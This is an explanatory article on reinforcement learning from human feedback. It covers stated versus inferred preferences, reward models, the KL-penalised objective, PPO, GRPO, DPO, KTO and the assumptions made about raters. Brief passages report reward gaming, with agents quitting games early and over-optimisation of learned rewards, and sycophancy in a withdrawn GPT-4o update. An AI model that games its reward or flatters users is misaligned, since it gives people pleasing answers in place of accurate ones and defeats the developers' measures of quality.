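# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limits when preferences are inferred rather than stated

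## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and when is a preference inferred rather than stated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare some of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that follows instructions, and it became a standard part of building chat assistants. Developers see only which answers people choose, and must infer from those choices what people want.

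A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text a person gives it is the prompt, and the text it produces is the response. Developers call this first training pretraining, and the model it produces is a base model. A base model makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce three more questions, because many web pages continue that way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, states, "A base model does not answer you." Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that teaches the model to answer.

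Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a model by trial and error. The model produces a response, the response receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less so. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. For example, a policy might answer "Suggest a name for my cat" with "Whiskers" one time in fifty. Training repeatedly adjusts these probabilities according to the reward, so the model's behavior depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

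### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

In chess, the rules determine the reward. Most of what people ask of an assistant has no such rules, and when designers try to write some, training tends to produce behavior that satisfies the rules as written but not as intended. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues give examples in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

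Researchers have long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, chose summarisation as a test case partly because such formulas match human judgement poorly. They trained models on a reward learned from people's judgements, and people preferred the results to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

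Another option is to skip the reward and have the model imitate good examples. This helps, and RLHF for language models usually starts with it, but it has limits. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, imitation training treats every departure from the example alike, so it penalizes an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym. A model that imitates also struggles to do better than the people it copies, and there are some things nobody can demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could steer its joints through one, and it was unclear how to write a reward for one, but anybody could watch two attempts and say which looked more like a backflip. One of the core intuitions behind the method, according to Lambert's introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human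 Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

### The three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that later work used as a template. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, people who write or judge responses for a developer, usually for pay.

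The raters first wrote example responses, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already behaved like an assistant. It is the base policy, which later training starts from and must stay close to. The base policy is different from the base model, which is the model produced by pretraining.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked several responses from best to worst, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that predicts how much people will prefer that response.

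In the last stage, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to get higher scores. No person judged the answers at this stage. Using a reward model makes the method practical, because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people could give. It also creates much of the risk, because the policy is trained on predictions of the raters' opinions instead of their actual judgements. Developers can repeat the process with new judgements of the improved policy's answers, though Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had only been through the first stage.

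### From backflips to chatbots

Learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards goes back at least to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The name RLHF came about a decade later. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, taking three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. Stiennon and colleagues gathered nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Part of this advantage came from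 the trained models' longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced it by about five percentage points. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Such a result shows only that training on raters' preferences produces responses raters prefer, so it matters that InstructGPT also improved on a measure other than preference. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, its answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

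### What place human preferences have in 2026

Almost all of InstructGPT's reward came from human rankings. Developers now mix several sources, and the biggest new one is reward that a program can check. If a maths problem has a known answer or a piece of code must pass a set of tests, a script can score the response without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* describes a usual order of work in which developers train on example responses first, then on preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, for reasoning and for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Some developers leave human preferences out of reinforcement learning altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model Mellum 2 was trained this way because a program could check the responses to every prompt in the training set. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose errors might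 have overwhelmed the training signal. The approach excludes tasks that no script can score, such as writing a condolence letter.

AI models now also do part of the raters' work, picking the better of two responses, partly because human data is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and reports that many teams new to the method use AI judgements or ready-made reward models instead of human data. He writes that nobody outside the developers knows the balance between human and AI preferences used for the latest models.

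Some developers also write down principles for how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in the constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists agreement with the Model Spec among the factors its developers weigh when they choose reward signals, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. A person or a model still has to judge responses against the written principles, so the principles change the criteria for judging but don't remove the need for a judge.

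People are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes information from users and human trainers in the training data, but this description is too broad to show how much of that information consists of preferences. None of these documents gives proportions. Human preference matters most where no program can check the answer, which is the case for a large part of what people ask an assistant for, such as advice, explanation, tone and tact.

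### Stated, volunteered and inferred preferences

Every preference described so far has been a stated preference, which is an answer to a question that someone asked in order to learn the preference. A rater who ranks summaries gives a stated preference. So does an ordinary ChatGPT user who picks one of two email drafts when asked which is better.

A preference is inferred when a developer derives it from something the user did for another reason. Suppose a user gets a single draft, copies it into a mail program and closes the window. The user was trying to send an email, and nobody asked for an opinion of the draft. A developer who records the copying and counts it in the draft's favour is inferring a preference.

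Volunteered feedback falls between stated and inferred preferences. A user who presses the thumbs-down button after getting the wrong opening hours for a museum means to send a message, unlike the user who copied the email. But the button is always there and most people have no need to press it, so a press also differs from an answer to a question that everyone is asked.

OpenAI says that before fully releasing a new model, it gives the model to a small share of users and looks at their choices in side-by-side comparisons (stated), their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (volunteered), and their usage patterns (inferred). This data is used for testing, and Lambert notes that applications differ in whether they use such data to train later models or only to compare existing ones. OpenAI has also used thumbs data in training. It added a reward based on that data when training the April 2025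 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to Anthropic's training summary, the company may train on chats and coding sessions when a user has sent feedback through the thumbs buttons or has otherwise agreed, but the summary doesn't specify whether the ratings themselves are ever used as a reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit feedback, which people give intentionally as feedback, from implicit feedback, which is a side effect of actions with other aims. Both a thumbs-up and a rater's verdict would count as explicit under their scheme. The two are still worth separating because users choose whether to press the button, while raters judge whatever they are given.

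Whether a preference is stated or inferred depends on why the person acted, not on the person's job or how the screen looks. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each prompt, and the user selects one, just as a rater would in a comparison task. But the user selects a picture in order to have it, so the preference is inferred. According to Lambert, the companies fine-tune their models on these selections. Learning from inferred preferences is not new. Stiennon and colleagues trace their way of fitting a reward model to earlier work on ranking search results, some of which learned from explicit ratings and some from clicks.

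Inferred preferences are attractive because raters must be paid, while users constantly leave evidence of their preferences for free. Kaufmann and colleagues grant that implicit feedback is often far more plentiful and may carry finer detail about what people prefer, but they judge explicit feedback the easiest to learn from.

### From behaviour to judgement, and from judgement to reward

Even a stated preference needs interpreting before a model can train on it. When a rater picks response B over response A, the developer learns that the rater preferred B, but not by how much or whether B was any good. As Lambert observes, both answers may be wrong and the rater may have chosen the less wrong one. Training needs a number for every response, including responses that no rater has seen. To estimate these numbers, Christiano and colleagues treated the reward as a hidden factor that explains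 the raters' judgements. They assumed that people are more likely to pick an option the further its reward exceeds the other's, then looked for the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable. Someone who assumed a different way of choosing could infer different rewards from the same picks.

When preferences are inferred, the user's judgement must first be inferred from their behaviour. A user who copies a drafted email may have liked it, liked only two sentences and rewritten the rest, or wanted to show a colleague how stilted it was. A user who rephrases a request may have received a bad response, or may have realised from a good one that the request was wrong. The copied draft was also shown alone, so if copying it expresses a preference, it is unclear what the user preferred it to. Kaufmann and colleagues raise a related difficulty with all feedback on a single item, which lacks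 the point of reference that a comparison provides.

People who know they are teaching may act differently from people who are simply doing a task, but a developer who mistakes one for the other can sometimes still infer the reward well. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Milli and Dragan in which treating teachers as if they were just doing the task could recover the reward better than correctly treating them as teachers. However, that result concerns people who were trying to teach, and the user with the email was not trying to teach.

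A developer who treats copying a response as approval converts that approval into a reward the same way as a rater's verdict, using the same assumption about how people choose. Any fault in that conversion therefore affects copies and clicks as much as paid comparisons. Such a fault is easiest to find when a rater answers a plain question about two responses, because nothing else is in doubt.

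## How do people's choices become a reward and a trained model?

Suppose someone asks a model for an email telling a landlord that the boiler has broken. The model writes two versions, a friendly one (A) and a formal one (B). A developer shows both to 100 raters, and 80 choose A. The developer has to turn those choices into a reward, then use the reward to change how often the model writes the friendly version.

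Developers get such pairs by giving a model the same prompt several times, which produces different responses because the model picks its words partly at random. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to rank four to nine responses at a time, because a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. When they shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, in which each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. It fitted the particular examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

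### From choices to a reward

The usual formula for turning choices into rewards comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

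Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap grows. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds. The raters chose the friendly email by four to one, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A 60% majority would give a gap of 0.41, and a 99% majority would give 4.6. A more general formula multiplies the gap by a rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward. The standard version sets this coefficient to 1.

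An 80–20 split is realistic. At that split, two raters picked at random would agree about the emails 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The reward model has to produce these gaps for responses in general. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a copy of a fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjusted the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all the choices:

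$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, and each $y$ is a response to it. If the network starts by giving both emails the same reward, the loss on every choice is ln 2, or 0.69. If A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, the loss is 0.22 for each of the 80 raters who chose A and 1.61 for each of the 20 who chose B, for an average of 0.50. If the gap grows to 3, the larger loss on the 20 choices of B raises the average to 0.65. The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which predicts that 80% of raters will choose A.

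If all 100 raters had chosen A, no finite gap would minimize the loss, which would keep falling as the gap grew. The same is true of any pair that only one rater has judged. Shared parameters limit the gap in such cases, because the network uses them for every pair and so must fit a judgment for a friendly email in one pair along with judgments against friendly emails in others.

### Why comparisons fix only the gaps

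Rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B predict an 80% majority for A, and so do rewards of 101.39 and 100. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. In this model, only the gap between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt is identifiable. Adding a constant to the rewards for every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, and that constant can differ between prompts because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

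Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared. If the soup recipe scores higher than the email, that doesn't mean people would be happier with the recipe. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example responses written by raters averaged zero, but that only sets a convenient baseline.

The missing constant does not matter for the training that follows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. The result about the best policy depends on what the policy is trained to maximise.

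### The objective and its solution

If the policy only had to maximise reward, the best policy would write the friendly email every time, and it would do so whether 80% of raters preferred it or 51%. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

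The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each response's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the responses the new policy gives. The weight λ, which many papers write as β, sets how strongly this movement is penalized.

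Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while real quality falls.

Suppose the base policy writes only the two emails, each half the time, and B's reward is 0. The objective then works out as follows.

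| Share of friendly emails | Average reward | KL divergence | Net at λ = 1 | Net at λ = 0.5 | Net at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 94% | 1.30 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.32 |

At λ = 1 the best share is 80%, at λ = 0.5 it is 94%, and at λ = 0.1 it is nearly 100%. There is no need to search for these values, because the best policy has an exact formula:

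$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

To get it, write the objective for one prompt as a sum over responses, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - \lambda \log (\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))\,]$. Since $r(y)$ equals $\lambda \log e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, it can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}$$

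The weights don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, gives the policy $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes $\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels.

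The solution reweights the base policy. At λ = 1, it multiplies the odds of the friendly email over the formal one by $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, so even odds become four to one. At λ = 0.5 the factor is 16. At λ = 0.1 it is $4^{10}$, so the policy produces the formal email about one time in a million, and an 80% majority becomes a near certainty. Small values of λ are common. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

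A model that always writes the friendly email satisfies 80% of people, whereas one that copies the raters' split satisfies only 68%, because it sometimes gives each group the other's favourite. Whether the developer wants near certainty still depends on why the 20 dissenters disagreed, which the recorded choices don't show. If they misread the question, always writing the friendly email is plainly right. But if they were thinking of a landlord who has ignored three friendly emails, people in that position never get the version they need.

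The result also depends on the base policy. If it had written the friendly email only 10% of the time, training at λ = 1 would raise that to 31%, and the model would still usually write the version that most raters rejected. A response that the base policy never gives has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the solution

Developers can't apply the formula directly to a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Instead, they move the policy towards the solution in small steps, using samples of its responses. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

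In PPO, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from this score. The penalty is λ times the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

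At the start the policy equals the base policy, so the penalty is zero. The friendly email (A) scores 1.39 and the formal one (B) scores 0, against an expected score of 0.69, so PPO makes A more likely and B less likely. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. B is now rarer than in the base policy, so its penalty is negative, which raises its score. At λ = 1, once A's share reaches 80%, both emails score 0.92 after the penalty. Neither has an advantage, so the policy stops changing at the solution the formula gives.

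In practice, the value function is an estimate and each step uses a limited sample, so a large update based on a few lucky samples could wreck the policy. PPO limits this risk by clipping, which removes any further gain from pushing a token's probability in the same direction once an update has changed it by more than a set proportion. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approximates a strict limit on the size of each update with much less computation. The KL penalty separately limits how far the policy ends up from the base policy over all updates.

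Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues gave the training objective a third term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

PPO is expensive because the value function is usually another large network. It is also hard to train: *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the reward typically arrives only at the last token, so the network has to guess from half an email how the whole will score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's case, and the group's average reward serves as the expected score. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

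$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO saves the memory that a value function would occupy, though Lambert notes that it often needs far more responses per prompt than PPO does.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards, which is all the reward model learned about how divided the raters were. In a group of 32 friendly and 32 formal emails, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1 whatever the gap, so a 55% majority pushes the policy as hard as a 95% majority. As a result, GRPO does not stop where the exact solution would in this two-email case. Lambert also warns that GRPO's way of computing the advantage introduces biases.

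*DeepSeekMath* also describes running the method in rounds, with the latest policy becoming the new base policy each time. This loosens the penalty. If the reward gap stays at 1.39 and λ at 1, an exact first round takes the friendly email from 50% to 80%, and a second takes it to 94%. A single round at λ = 0.5 would give the same result.

Some recent work drops the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on maths problems, omits it and takes its reward from a rule-based checker. Omitting the penalty is easier to defend when a program can verify the answer than when the reward is an estimate of people's preferences. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so if 51% of people preferred one response to another, the policy would never give the other.

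If training mostly reweights the answers a model could already give, it should make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. DeepSeek's results on maths problems fit this prediction. After reinforcement learning, its 7-billion-parameter model's most common answer across several attempts was right more often, but the model was no more likely to get at least one attempt right. This was one small model from 2024, and newer systems trained for much longer might behave differently.

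### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can use a reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the base policy writes N responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With two responses, the user gets a formal email only if both are formal, so the friendly share rises from 50% to 75%. With four it is 94%, the same as at λ = 0.5, and with ten it is 99.9%.

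*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that best-of-N also amounts to reweighting the base policy. The weight depends on a response's rank among everything the base policy might write, and a larger N favours the top of that ranking more strongly. This result describes the selection exactly, whereas PPO only approximates the formula for the trained policy. But best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it ignores the size of the gap, as GRPO does in the two-email case, and would favour A just as strongly if 51 raters had chosen it.

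Best-of-N takes a lot of computation because the model must generate N responses for every question. Rafailov and colleagues found that on one dialogue task the benefit levelled off only at around 128 responses. They used best-of-N as a strong baseline for their own method but judged it impractical for everyday use.

### DPO: training on the choices directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses the exact solution in reverse. The formula says which policy is best for a given reward, so it also says which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

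$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the raters' choices that contains nothing but the policy and the base policy. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

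$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} \right)$$

The developer adjusts the policy itself to minimise this loss. For the two emails, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 1.39. This means the policy writes the friendly email 80% of the time at λ = 1 and 94% of the time at λ = 0.5, the same answers as before. There is no explicit KL penalty, but the base policy in the formula has the same effect, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

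Each training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the rejected response higher. Near the best value, each of the 20 choices for B pushes four times as hard as each of the 80 for A, so the two sides balance. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could ruin the model, to the point where it answered a request for a summary by repeating the word "when".

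On a task with a known true reward, writing film reviews with a positive tone, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the base policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same solution, so the difference shows how far PPO can fall short of it in practice. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO's inventors ran these comparisons, using models with at most 6 billion parameters.

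DPO has its own drawbacks. It usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, often from an earlier version of the model, so it gets no feedback on the responses the policy gives as training changes it. *DeepSeekMath* tested how much this matters with a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers to maths problems. Answers from the starting model worked about as well as fresh ones early in training, but clearly worse later on. DPO's reward also exists only inside the policy, whereas a separate reward model can score fresh responses that no person has seen. Kaufmann and colleagues add that developers can test a separate reward model on its own before training anything on it.

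### KTO: learning from single responses

Every method described so far needs either comparisons or a reward learned from them. Users rarely supply comparisons, because they usually get only one version of an email. The developer can at best mark that response as good or bad, and DPO can't train on a good response without a worse one to the same prompt.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to that theory, people judge an outcome by whether it is better or worse than a reference point, and each extra gain or loss matters less the further they already are from that point. They also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

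KTO takes its reward from the policy, much as DPO does: a response's implied reward, $\hat r$, is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Instead of comparing this with a rejected response, it compares it with a reference point $z$:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} w_{\text{good}}\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\kappa(\hat r - z)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is marked good} \\ w_{\text{bad}}\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\kappa(z - \hat r)\big)\big] & \text{if it is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

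Minimising the loss pushes good responses above the reference point $z$ and bad ones below it. The number κ controls how quickly the push fades as a response moves away from $z$, and the two weights set how much good and bad labels count.

In principle, $z$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy, which is the average implied reward of the policy's current responses. This discourages the model from making one good email more probable by changing its behaviour across the board, because the divergence then rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing $z$ exactly would mean generating many new responses, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a training batch with the response to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative average with zero.

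Part of the motivation was a surprising result from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who tested a simplified form of PPO without a reward model. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, and this matched DPO on all but the largest of seven models. The result suggested that a plain good-or-bad label might provide most of the information training needs.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly with GPT-4 as the judge. The test most relevant to interaction data trained Mistral 7B on only one response per prompt, which left no pairs and cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 still rated the resulting model's answers above the dataset's reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result is better read as a tie, which is still good for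 KTO because it used much less data.

The method also works when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the good examples from one dataset, leaving ten bad for every good, and raised the weight on good examples to about 13 to compensate. The model still did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the data. They recommend setting the weights so that good examples count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as bad ones. This reverses the loss aversion in prospect theory, and they suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most tests. *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also describes it as robust to uneven labels.

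KTO treats disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose 100 users receive the friendly email, 80 mark it good and 20 mark it bad, and the two weights are equal. In DPO, the minority's pushes grow as the policy moves away from them, until they balance the majority's. In KTO, a good label and a bad label on the same response always push equally hard in opposite directions, so the 80 outweigh the 20 at every stage, even as the pushes fade. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage when the minority labels are mistakes. They prove that a KTO update with equal weights moves the policy towards the majority's choice, whereas DPO can leave the minority's choice more probable if the base policy favoured it strongly enough, as when λ = 1 lifted the friendly email only to 31%. They acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

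These experiments show that good-or-bad labels can replace pairs. They are weaker evidence about labels inferred from behaviour, because the data came from existing preference datasets such as OpenAssistant. Ethayarajh and colleagues split the pairs into single responses, labelling each preferred one as good and each rejected one as bad. A log of when users copy a response or rephrase a request contains no such labels, so a developer has to infer them before KTO can use it.

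## What does the training assume about raters, and do raters behave that way?

Apart from KTO, the methods described so far use the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's choices into a reward. The model converts an 80–20 split between two emails into a reward gap of 1.39. For that conversion to be correct, raters must have a preference before anyone asks for it, and depart from it only through random slips that are equally common for everyone. Adding another option must not change how they compare the first two. They must also all want the same thing, and it must be what the developer believes they are judging. Psychologists have long had evidence against several of these assumptions, and researchers have more recently begun to test them on the kind of judgements used to train AI models.

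### The Boltzmann model

Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of a more general formula, the Boltzmann model, which economists and psychologists have used since the 1950s. Someone choosing from a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows they pick the best option more often. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst. With two options the formula reduces to $\sigma(\beta[r(A) - r(B)])$, which is the Bradley-Terry model when β is 1.

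Raters' choices can identify only the product of β and the reward gap. The 80–20 split fits a gap of 1.39 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.69 with β = 2 equally well. Setting β to 1 therefore only sets the units of reward, provided every rater has the same β on every question.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. On average, such a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues use the one with the greatest entropy (the most spread out), because any other would assume extra information about the person. Maximising $-\sum p \log p$ while holding the average reward fixed gives $\log p(c) = \beta\, r(c) + \text{constant}$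 for every option $c$, which is the Boltzmann formula. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

Suppose three emails have rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. At β = 1, a person picks them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, for an average reward of 0.99. Someone who never picks the middle email, but picks the best 71% of the time and the worst 29%, gets the same average. The entropy rule selects the first pattern because the second includes an unexplained aversion to the middle email.

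The maximum-entropy argument is weaker than it looks for the comparisons used in RLHF. With only two options, the average shortfall already determines how often a rater picks each one, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The assumption that matters in practice is that one β holds across many different pairs, and the derivation doesn't justify it. A rater who fell short by the same ε on every pair would need a β of 1 for a gap of 1.39 and about 0.6 for a gap of 0.69. Maximum entropy is a rule for what to assume about someone when you know only how well they choose on average. It is not evidence that people choose that way, and a developer who knows that raters favour, say, the response on the right has a reason to use a different model.

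Jeon and colleagues mainly wanted to extend the model to many kinds of feedback. For each kind, the model needs a set of options the person chose from and a rule that connects each option to some behaviour with a reward. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the switch or leave it alone, and the matching behaviours are standing still and carrying on. When someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the options are all the instructions they might have given. A robot that never moved would obey, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put. The model treats a scolding as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. To combine several such signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known.

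The set of options a person chose from is often a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Paid raters comparing two responses see both options on the screen, so no guess is needed, and the Boltzmann model is most likely to be right in this case.

### Does the preference exist before the question?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no view but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a view the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so another wording or another day might produce a different one. People choose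 differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, and they sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the data used for RLHF consists of non-attitudes and constructed preferences, and that developers should check for these before asking how to combine different people's preferences. In the Boltzmann model, a non-attitude corresponds to a β of 0 on that question, while a constructed preference corresponds to a reward that changes with the wording. A developer can discard non-attitudes, but a constructed preference still carries some information about what the person cares about, so it calls for a different remedy.

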